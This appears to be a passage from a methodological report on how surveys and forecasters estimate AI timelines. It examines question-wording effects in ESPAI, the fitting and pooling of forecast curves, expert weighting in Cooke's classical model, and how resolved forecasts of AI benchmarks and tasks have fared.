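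Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists reviewing the field can misread the definition that way, a researcher hurrying through a survey probably can too.

The organisers could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. They could give half of the FAOL group the sentence about undisrupted science, and ask half of the group about FAOL before the individual jobs. They could also ask a few people about both milestones, point out that one seems to imply the other, and see which date those people change.

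Rewording doesn't always change answers that much. In 2023 the organisers asked about human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, in three ways. The median was 5% when the cause was AI advances, 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years", and 10% when the cause was a human inability to control AI. These answers are close, but it is odd that the third is the highest, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the wording. Those who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

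### Experiments on other quantities

Surveys about HLMI can show that two questions get different answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth. To find that out, researchers need to ask about quantities whose values they can look up or wait for.

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two forms by having participants compare a series of bets. One method fixed a probability and used the comparisons to find the matching value, while the other fixed a value and used them to find its probability. Fixing the value gave slightly more accurate answers and took slightly less time, and most participants preferred it.

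In ESPAI, asking about fixed values gives later dates, so this result is evidence for 34 years over 17, but only weak evidence. The advantage of fixed values was small, and the participants reached each answer through several comparisons, whereas ESPAI respondents typed three numbers. An advantage on familiar quantities may also disappear when the event has no precedent.

Zhu and colleagues found more mixed results in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a study with 1,147 people and 36 questions. Quantile answers were much more reliable. The correlation between people's results on a test and a retest was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. The out-of-sample R², which is the share of variation that a statistical model explains in data it hasn't seen, was 0.66 for quantiles and 0.17 for probabilities. But quantile answers were more often incoherent,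 as when someone puts the 75% quantile below the median.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because reliability and accuracy are different properties. A retest correlation measures reliability, meaning whether the people who gave unusually high or low answers the first time did so again the second time. An error that everyone shares doesn't affect it. If fixed-probability questions halved everyone's estimated waiting time, the correlation would be the same as without the error. The correlation of 0.58 is therefore not evidence about whether 17 or 34 years is the better forecast.

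Reliability matters most when there are few answers. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, an analyst would need about four times as many probability questions to match the reliability that Zhu and colleagues found for quantiles. That is a serious burden in an interview with one expert, or when an organisation wants to pick out its best forecasters. In ESPAI, more than 800 people answered each form of the HLMI question, so averaging removes most of their random error, but not any bias they share.

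The raw ESPAI answers show that both forms of the question confuse some people. Some respondents who were asked for a number of years typed a calendar year such as 2033. Others wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. There were also 196 participants (7%) who gave cumulative probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. Seven of them gave probabilities for the three deadlines that added up to 100%, so they had probably read the deadlines as separate bins. Analysts can find and remove such answers, but they can't identify respondents who understood the question and were still swayed by the numbers in it.

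### Why fixed years might give later dates

Any explanation of the HLMI results has to account for the fixed-year group's lower median probabilities at all three deadlines.

Partition dependence doesn't fit this pattern. A pull towards equal shares would draw each answer towards 50%, or towards 25%, 50% and 75% if people saw the three deadlines as the borders of four bins. These targets are all at or above the group's corresponding answers of 10%, 30% and 50%, so correcting for the pull would lower the fixed-year probabilities and widen the gap.

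Anchoring on the named years is a more promising explanation. A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take the list as a hint about which dates are reasonable, while one who has to supply the years gets no such hint. But this list could pull people's answers either way, depending on what they believed beforehand. The organisers could test for anchoring by randomly assigning people different lists, such as 5, 10 and 20 years; 10, 20 and 40 years; or 20, 40 and 80 years. Every list contains 20 years, so people with stable beliefs would give it the same probability whichever list they saw. If people anchor on the range, the probability should be lowest when 20 years is the nearest deadline and highest when it is the furthest.

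People may also anchor on their own previous answers, as Prava and colleagues found in other surveys. A respondent who anchors while working from the nearest deadline to the furthest would start with a low probability and raise it too little each time, so their curve would reach 50% too late. One who works from 10% up to 90% would start with an early year and move too little from there, so their 50% date would be too early. Anchoring would therefore make the two forms' answers differ in the direction that ESPAI found. But it can't explain why the first answers already differed by a factor of two, since respondents had not yet given any HLMI date or probability to anchor on. Asking half of each group to start with the last deadline, or with 90%, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from anchoring.

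The wording of the fixed-probability question also seems to imply that HLMI will arrive. People who doubt this may answer as if it will, whereas with fixed years they can give lower probabilities. A rough calculation shows that this could produce a gap of about the observed size. If the fixed-year group gave HLMI a 60% chance of ever arriving, dividing their answers by 60% gives their probabilities conditional on its arrival, which are 17%, 50% and 83%. These are fairly close to the other group's 23%, 50% and 77%.

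The 60% is an assumption chosen to make the numbers fit, and nobody knows whether respondents were that doubtful. Only a sixth of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date. Either most of them were confident that human-level machines would come, or they forgot their doubts because of how the question was asked. Asking both groups first whether HLMI will ever arrive, as LEAP does with AGI, would help show which is true. If the explanation is right, the gap should nearly vanish when everyone answers that question and then gives dates assuming HLMI arrives.

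The wording of the probabilities may matter as well. The organisers described 10% as "a small chance", 50% as "an even chance" and 90% as "a high chance". If people respond to the words and mostly ignore the numbers, as O'Hagan's taxi example suggests they might, then the year they give for "a small chance" could be their 3% or 20% date. The organisers could check by replacing 10% with 20% for some respondents while keeping the words the same. If respondents were using the numbers, those shown 20% would give later years than those shown 10%.

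A more direct check would let people see both forms. After a respondent gives probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%, the survey software could display the 50% date these answers imply, 40 years away, with a question about whether it seems too early or too late. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues used a similar check on inflation forecasts. This would show which answer people stand by when they notice the conflict, though they might stand by the less accurate one. Analysts have to score the answers against outcomes to learn which form is more accurate. ESPAI also uses both forms to ask about dozens of narrower tasks, whose outcomes will be known long before HLMI's.

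### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

Even if people answer a question well, an analyst can report their answers as if they had answered a different one. This happened with one of LEAP's first results. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked panelists to forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in November 2025, it reported these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer.

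A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that the panelists had never given these probabilities and that there was no obvious way to derive them from what they had been asked. The objection is correct. Here are three imaginary panelists who would all forecast the same average share for the rapid scenario:

| What the panelist expects in 2030 | Average share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
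|---|---|---|
| 23% of the panel will certainly choose it | 23% | 0% |
| A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
| A 45% chance that 51% of the panel chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 45% |

The share equals the probability only for the second panelist, who expects the panel to be unanimous. LEAP's experts disagree widely about the future, and if they still disagree about the present in 2030, the first panelist's expectation is more realistic. The forecast is also weak evidence of what a panelist believes will happen. Someone convinced that progress will be rapid might answer 23% because they expect most of their colleagues to deny it.

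No instrument measures whether progress has been "rapid", so the organisers need another way to settle the forecast, and they can hold a vote of the panel. But settling the question by vote doesn't make a forecast of vote shares the probability of an event.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report by Murphy and colleagues. According to the new text, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. The institute also corrected the text to say that the scenario would match only "some of these claims". A panelist choosing the closest of three descriptions could pick "rapid" in a world with superb AI programmers and no new cancer cures.

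LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the main problem because its outcome is yes or no, depending on whether a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The answer is therefore a real probability, although it is still the probability that the panel will agree AGI exists, rather than the probability that it does.

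## Turning a few answers into one curve, and many curves into one

ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI comes from curves that the analysts fitted to each respondent's three answers and then averaged. The respondents never saw a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers with different methods to see how much the published dates depend on the analysts' choices.

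If analysts reported the raw answers instead of fitting curves, they could not combine the two halves of the sample, because one half gave years and the other gave probabilities. They would also have trouble comparing surveys, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each one.

### Three points and a gamma curve

The earlier ESPAI analyses used the gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves with two adjustable parameters. Such a curve can pass through two points but generally not three. The median fixed-probability answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for 10%, 50% and 90%, and a gamma curve through the first two points comes close to the third, reaching 90% after about 53 years. But if a respondent answers 10, 20 and 100 years, the gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after 35 years and makes the event practically certain by year 100.

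The analyst therefore needs a rule for weighing an error at one point against an error at another. The ESPAI analysts minimized the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fitted badly under this rule, it tended to match two points well and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raised the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

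Under squared error, that miss counts about the same as turning 50% into 60%. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, it is

loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 while p stays between them. Turning 90% into 99.98% now adds about 26 times as much loss as turning 50% into 60%. With this rule, the gamma curves were no longer far off at one of the points.

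Minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, yet the averaged curve hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to log loss. He thinks this may be because most of the fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why, since some of the errors were biased in one direction.

### Curves that pass through every point

An analyst can also choose a curve with as many parameters as there are answers. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, review distributions built directly from an expert's quantiles. One of the most flexible is the metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016. If Q(u) is the value at quantile u, and L stands for ln(u/(1 − u)), then

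Q(u) = a₁ + a₂L + a₃(u − 0.5)L + a₄(u − 0.5) + …

The first two terms give a logistic distribution, which is symmetric and bell-shaped. The third term makes it lopsided, and further terms allow more complicated shapes. Each quantile gives one linear equation, so three quantiles determine three coefficients. For a forecaster with quartiles of 2040, 2050 and 2065, the coefficients are 2050, 11.4 and 9.1.

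The Myerson distribution, another curve in the review, stretches one side of a normal curve until it matches the median and both quartiles. A variant starts from a logistic curve, which has heavier tails. All three pass exactly through 2040, 2050 and 2065, but they disagree further out:

| Curve | 10% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalog with three terms | 2033 | 2083 | 2123 |
| Myerson | 2034 | 2085 | 2141 |
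| Myerson, logistic version | 2033 | 2088 | 2184 |

The forecaster has said nothing that favours 2123 over 2184. Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for one more quantile in the tail and switching to a heavier-tailed curve if the first curve's tail is too thin.

The metalog also can't fit every set of answers. For some quantiles, the formula assigns a higher probability to an earlier year. With three quartiles, it works only if the longer of the two gaps around the median is less than about 2.4 times the shorter. Quartiles of 2030, 2034 and 2045 fail this test, and many people who expect AGI soon have lopsided distributions of this kind. A version with a lower bound uses the logarithm of the time after that bound, and it can fit these quartiles if the bound is the start of 2027.

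Adamczewski used his own proprietary curves, which also match all three points. He tried several standard families too, and none of them changed ESPAI's averaged curve much. This result should not reassure someone who has interviewed only one expert, because there are no other curves to average out a bad fit.

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution when a quantity has limits at both ends, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has a limit at only one end. Their panelists give only quartiles, so half of each person's probability lies outside the range of their answers. The researchers warn that the results may be less reliable outside that range.

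### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every forecaster has a curve, the analyst can combine the curves in two directions. The linear pool takes each year and averages the probabilities that people give it. Quantile averaging takes each probability and averages the years. The results can differ greatly:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
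| Second forecaster | 2040 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Average of the quantiles | 2034 | 2040 | 2049 |
| Linear pool | about 2030 | about 2036 | about 2050 |

By 2030 the first forecaster is at 50% and the second is close to zero, so the pooled probability is about 25%. By 2050 the first is close to 100% and the second is at 50%, so the pooled probability is about 75%. The pooled median therefore falls between 2030 and 2050, and the exact year depends on the tails of the fitted curves. The table's median of 2036 comes from fitting Myerson curves.

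Quantile averaging puts half of the probability on the years from 2034 to 2049. On the same Myerson curves, the first forecaster gives that period 19% and the second gives it 38%, so the combined forecast puts more probability on the compromise period than either forecaster does. The linear pool gives that period 28%.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always produce the same mean but that quantile averaging produces a lower variance. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of a linear pool. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the pooled mean, then

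variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average variance of the individual forecasts, and the second measures the forecasters' disagreement. The variance of a quantile average never exceeds the first sum. Using the linear pool therefore means counting disagreement as uncertainty, while averaging quantiles means treating it as error that cancels out.

Either view can be right. Suppose one forecaster understands how AGI will arrive, the other doesn't, and the reader can't tell which is which. The linear pool then correctly describes the reader's uncertainty, which is also why Cotra mixed her anchors instead of averaging their exponents. But if both forecasters are estimating next year's economic growth from slightly different data, the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either. Widening the forecast because they differ would make it too vague.

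The evidence is also split. In forecasts of American growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better than the linear pool, whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts assessed uncertain quantities. Quantile averages gave the most concentrated forecasts but lost statistical accuracy. In 28 of the studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate, compared with the two or three rejections expected if all 49 were accurate.

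Forecasts of AGI seem closer to the second case. Experts disagree about what is needed to build it, and people's intervals are usually too narrow already, so a combined forecast that removes the disagreement is likely to be overconfident. Nobody can test this on AGI dates yet.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

LEAP's pooled distributions are linear pools of the fitted curves, weighted to bring the panel closer to the population of experts it is meant to represent. Murphy and colleagues use the variance formula to split the total variation into forecasters' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Across all questions that let people express uncertainty, forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. Their own uncertainty accounted for 53% on the proportion of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars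 in 2030, and 41% on the proportion of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs that year.

The pool gives a wider range than the median answers. For the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030, the experts' median answers for the lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. The pooled quartiles were 7.3% and 34.6%, a 44% wider interval. On a question with the average 49–51 split, averaging quantiles instead would give a standard deviation at least 30% smaller than the pool's.

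The split also depends partly on the fitted tails, because variance is sensitive to extreme values. For example, replacing normal curves with logistic curves that have the same quartiles raises each person's variance by 24%. A within-forecaster share of 49% under normal curves would then become 54% from the same answers, so "roughly half" is a safer description than 49%.

### Medians and the geometric mean of odds

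An analyst can also take the median of the forecasters' curves at each year or at each probability. If a third forecaster, with quartiles of 2033, 2038 and 2045, joins the two in the example and the three curves don't cross, the median curve is the third forecaster's own. Moving the second forecaster's dates a century later would not change it. Taking the median protects the result from extreme answers, but it discards most of the information about how much the forecasters disagree.

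*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median of experts' probabilities at each value gives the same curve as taking the median of their quantiles at each probability. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the average probability when the experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers read much of the same work and may share errors, so the calibration result may not apply to them.

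Averaging the years was impractical for ESPAI. Waiting times have no upper limit, so a few enormous answers dominate the mean. The mean wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40.

The choice also affects comparisons between surveys. LEAP's Wave 8, in spring 2026, got its 2050 date for AGI by taking the median of the years that individual experts named, whereas ESPAI got 2047 by averaging probabilities. Part of any difference between such dates could therefore come from how the answers were combined.

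Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives more weight to extreme forecasts than averaging the probabilities does. In Adamczewski's example, one forecast stays at 10% while the other drops from 1% to 0.1%. The average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

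The method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product zero regardless of the other answers, a single 100% makes the odds infinite, and having both leaves the result undefined. Many ESPAI respondents gave one of these answers, and many of the fitted curves also reach values that a computer can't distinguish from 0% or 100%.

Analysts can cap extreme answers, but then the cap largely determines the result. Suppose one person says 0% and another says 50%. If the analyst raises the 0% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds gives a combined forecast of 3%. Raising it to 1% gives 9%, and raising it to 10% gives 25%, which is also the ordinary average of 0% and 50%. Adamczewski similarly found that averaging the ESPAI survey's probabilities gave roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with a cap near 10% and 90%. He considers that cap extreme, since the survey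 questions used those same probabilities.

### What moved the ESPAI dates

Adamczewski's preferred analysis changes the curve family, takes medians instead of averages, and merges the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL):

| Analysis | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
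| Tasks and occupations merged, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper gives 2116 rather than 2110 as the 50% date for occupations.)

The new curve family accounts for very little of the change. Merging the milestones and taking medians matter much more. Because it uses medians, the merged forecast reaches 80% earlier than either original curve, even though half of its weight comes from the much later answers about occupations. In the milestones Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the average and later overtook it, so it rose more steeply.

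The steep rise can give a false impression of certainty. For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts for occupations cluster near 0% and 100%. Suppose 51% of respondents give a probability of 5% and the other 49% give 95%. The median is 5%. If 2% of the respondents move to the higher group, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises only from 49% to 51%. The median curve then climbs quickly because the middle respondent is now in the higher group, although respondents are as divided as before.

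Adamczewski chose medians because they give the same answer in both directions, but he rates his confidence that they improve the pooling method as "very low." He is much more confident about using curves that match the stated points, although that change made the least difference.

He argues for merging on the grounds that tasks and occupations describe nearly the same milestone, and that readers will remember only one headline anyway. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both milestones, and 13 gave neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, however, still quotes both original dates, 2047 and 2116.

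Merging the answers about the two milestones prevents people from choosing the date they like, but it produces a forecast for a question that nobody answered. The equal weights are also the analyst's decision. To get them, Adamczewski had to resample the answers about occupations, because fewer people had received that question. Until someone explains the gap between the two milestones, publishing both dates is more informative than publishing only the merged date, 2073.

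Adamczewski's other recommendation, which is easier to accept, is to shade the middle half of the individual curves. Earlier plots instead showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which measures only how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. A casual reader could mistake this narrow band for the range of expert opinion. The middle half of the curves give probabilities of automation from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A band covering 95% of the curves would fill almost the whole plot. Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions people received rather than from disagreement.

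### Weighting experts by test questions

Unlike these surveys, Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who have forecast well. It measures this with test questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) describes a version in which experts give their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for each question. These create six intervals, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true values.

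The analyst counts how many true values fall in each interval and computes

statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the observed share in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. Two imaginary experts who answer ten questions might do as follows:

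| | Below 5% | 5–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–95% | Above 95% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |

Six of ten true values fall outside Expert A's 90% intervals, which are far too narrow. A second score, for information, rewards concentrated distributions. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and then combines the weighted curves in a linear pool. TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*, a page from a course on the method, confirms that the model averages distributions and not quantiles.

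If A's information score is twice B's, their weights are 2% and 98%. If A and B were the two forecasters in the earlier example, with A expecting AGI around 2030 and B around 2050, the pooled curve would be almost identical to B's. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by several powers of ten, so narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration.

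Cooke designed his scores this way because he thinks rules such as the CRPS penalize overprecision too lightly. In his example, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster spreads probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and the other from 0.3 to 0.7. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, although 30% of the outcomes fall outside the first forecaster's range and 60% fall outside the second's. The rule can therefore rank two flawed forecasts equally when one is much worse calibrated. The example doesn't show that the CRPS rewards dishonesty, since a forecaster who gives the full range from 0 to 1 scores better than either, at 0.167.

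Cooke compares his performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies, with 615 experts. Performance weights gave better calibration scores in 45 studies and better combined scores in 53. This comparison favours his method because it uses the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pool. The latest analysis of that kind, by Cooke and others, found a difference between the two methods that would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

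The researchers also tested whether experts differ in skill at all. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times and compared the scrambled panels with the real one. Differences between members were larger in the real panels than luck could easily explain, but Cooke estimates that the differences may be noise in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

The weights can also worsen calibration or fail to improve it. In a study labelled "Nebraska", they cut the calibration score from 0.37 to 0.03. In one labelled "Spain", the score was below 0.0001 with either method. Cooke acknowledges that ten test questions can reveal only gross differences between experts. When the analyst picks the cut-off that maximizes the pool's score, usually only one or two experts keep any weight, so the forecast depends heavily on their views.

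For AI timelines, an analyst could write test questions about chip prices or benchmark scores that will be known within a year. An expert who does well on them may still have no special insight into AGI. The calibration score also treats the questions as independent, so an expert who happened to expect a general speed-up in AI could look skilled on all ten questions after being right only about the speed-up.

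## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, mathematics medals and AI performance on dozens of narrower tasks, and many of those outcomes are now known. How good the forecasts look depends partly on which ones an analyst grades, and the obvious choice is misleading for forecasts of dates.

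### Why early arrivals make forecasters look too cautious

Comparing forecast dates with actual dates can make a calibrated forecaster look too cautious, because only milestones that have already arrived can be compared. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2045. If these forecasts are calibrated, about one of the ten should have arrived by the end of 2026. Say one arrived in 2025 and the other nine have not arrived yet. An analyst who compares dates would see only a milestone that came 20 years before the forecaster's median, and would conclude that the forecaster is far too cautious about AI, even though exactly as many milestones arrived as the forecaster expected.

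The remedy is to score the probability that the forecaster gave for each milestone arriving by now, including the milestones that have not arrived. Analysts often use the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The forecaster gave each of the ten milestones a 10% chance, so the squared error is 0.81 for the one that arrived and 0.01 for each of the others, for an average of 0.09. A rival who gave all ten a 50% chance has a smaller error on the milestone that arrived but a much worse average of 0.25.

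Ten milestones are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see none arrive 35% of the time and three or more arrive 7% of the time. They are not independent, so surprises tend to come in clusters.

### Why an honest median moves later

A forecaster who gets to the end of a year without AGI has to take the probability they had placed on that year and spread it over the remaining possibilities. If F is the original cumulative distribution and the event has not happened by date s, the new median m satisfies

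F(m) = (1 + F(s))/2

This effect can be large. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. In June 2026, the forecasts gave AGI a 27% chance of arriving before 2028, 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 and 68% before 2035. These forecasts come from separate questions, but combining them into one curve gives a median in early 2030. If 2028 begins without AGI and nobody has learned anything else, the new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 63.5%, halfway between 27% and 100%. That date is around May 2033. The median would move by more than three years in 18 months without anyone changing their mind about how AI develops.

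Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the easier one requires an AI that can pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires an AI that can give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. For both, the AI must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices. On Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026, the forecast dates were 23 August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

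Metaculus users think there is about an even chance that the easier kind of system will not arrive by 23 August 2028. If it doesn't, the forecast date will have moved later without anyone having made a mistake. The question closes if such a system arrives sooner, so people who follow only open questions will tend to see dates move later, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

A median that moves earlier is stronger evidence that a forecaster has changed their mind than one that moves later, because the passage of time alone pushes medians later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Daniel Kokotajlo's views. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the project reads as a median of perhaps 2070. His median was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027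 by the end of 2022. The first two medians are rough guesses from a single probability, but he clearly changed his mind. His median later returned to 2030, which is weaker evidence of a change, since a few years without AGI could have moved it that far.

Metaculus has a fairly good record on AI questions that have resolved. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The rule estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat it by 0.88 points on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. The margin may be smaller on AI questions because AI is harder to forecast or because Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

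### ESPAI's narrow tasks

In 2016, the ESPAI respondents forecast 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. Grace and colleagues noted that many of these were due within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable the experts were. Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks, whether or not AI had achieved them, using the answers to fixed-probability questions. He asked how likely the median respondent had thought each task would be after five and a half years. (The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so he allowed one more year.)

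Levermore estimates that the respondents expected AI to achieve about nine tasks by February 2023, and he judges that it had achieved ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. Placing every date 1.5 times as far away would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and placing every date 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29, so their forecasts of the overall pace were about right. Progress was faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

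The respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. But when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the respondents knew something about the order. He rounded most probabilities down to the nearest stated one, such as from 30% to 10%, which probably worsened their score.

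Alexander graded the same forecasts by comparing median dates with actual dates, and found six too early and six too late. He counted overdue tasks, which removes part of the selection problem but not all of it, because in 2023 a forecast with a median of 2026 could only turn out too late or remain undecided.

| Task | 2016: 10% likely | 2016: 50% | 2016: 90% | 2022: 50% | Happened, according to Alexander |
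|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021–22 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The years between the 10% and 90% dates form an 80% interval, though Alexander calls it a 90% one. He found only one miss in the 2016 forecasts, for Angry Birds, but the 90% date had passed for only three of the 32 tasks by February 2023, so few forecasts could yet have missed by being too early. The early ends of the intervals were better tested, because the 10% dates had passed for 28 tasks. About three of those tasks should have happened before their 10% dates, and at most one did, so the early ends were, if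 anything, slightly too early.

The 2022 survey did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, all before their median dates and eight before their 10% dates. Three of the nine had already been achieved when the survey went out, which may have confused respondents. But at least five of the other six also came before their 10% dates. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect at most three of the 29 tasks not yet achieved at the time of the survey to ever come before their 10% dates, and fewer to do so in the first year.

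ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and accounts for five of the tasks achieved earlier than forecast, so these are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Respondents had put those five tasks four to ten years away, much as they did for tasks that had already been achieved. But confusion about past achievements can't explain their forecasts for these five, which had not been achieved when the survey was run.

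Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years, whatever year it is. The median forecast moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. He treats an unchanged date as the ideal unless there is new information, but each year that passes without the event is itself new information. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly up to some final year should move the median half a year later for each such year, or three years over six.

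His figures support him better when we separate the tasks into two groups. For the 23 tasks he lists as not yet achieved, the typical forecast date moved two years later between the two surveys, which honest updating could explain. For the other nine, it moved five years later, even though AI had already achieved them or was about to.

### The XPT's resolved questions

XPT participants forecast benchmark scores for a fixed date, which avoids the selection problem because every such question resolves on schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Three were about the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International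 Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Probability given to the outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures presumably give the probability of a result at least as good as the actual one, or of a gold at least as early, since a forecast on a continuous scale gives almost no probability to any exact score. If so, superforecasters' 80% intervals, which leave 10% at each end, would have contained only the QuALITY result. Experts' 80% intervals would have contained all three benchmark results but not the Olympiad gold. At 90%, superforecasters' intervals would have contained three of the four outcomes, and experts' intervals would have contained all four. These are group figures, so they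 don't show how often individuals' intervals contained the outcome.

The Olympiad question needs more caution because it asked for a date and resolved only because the event happened. The tournament's other questions about AI dates, such as the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, are still open. Leaving out the Olympiad raises the averages to 12% and 30%. All three benchmark results were still better than both groups expected, but they are not independent surprises, since better language models raised every score.

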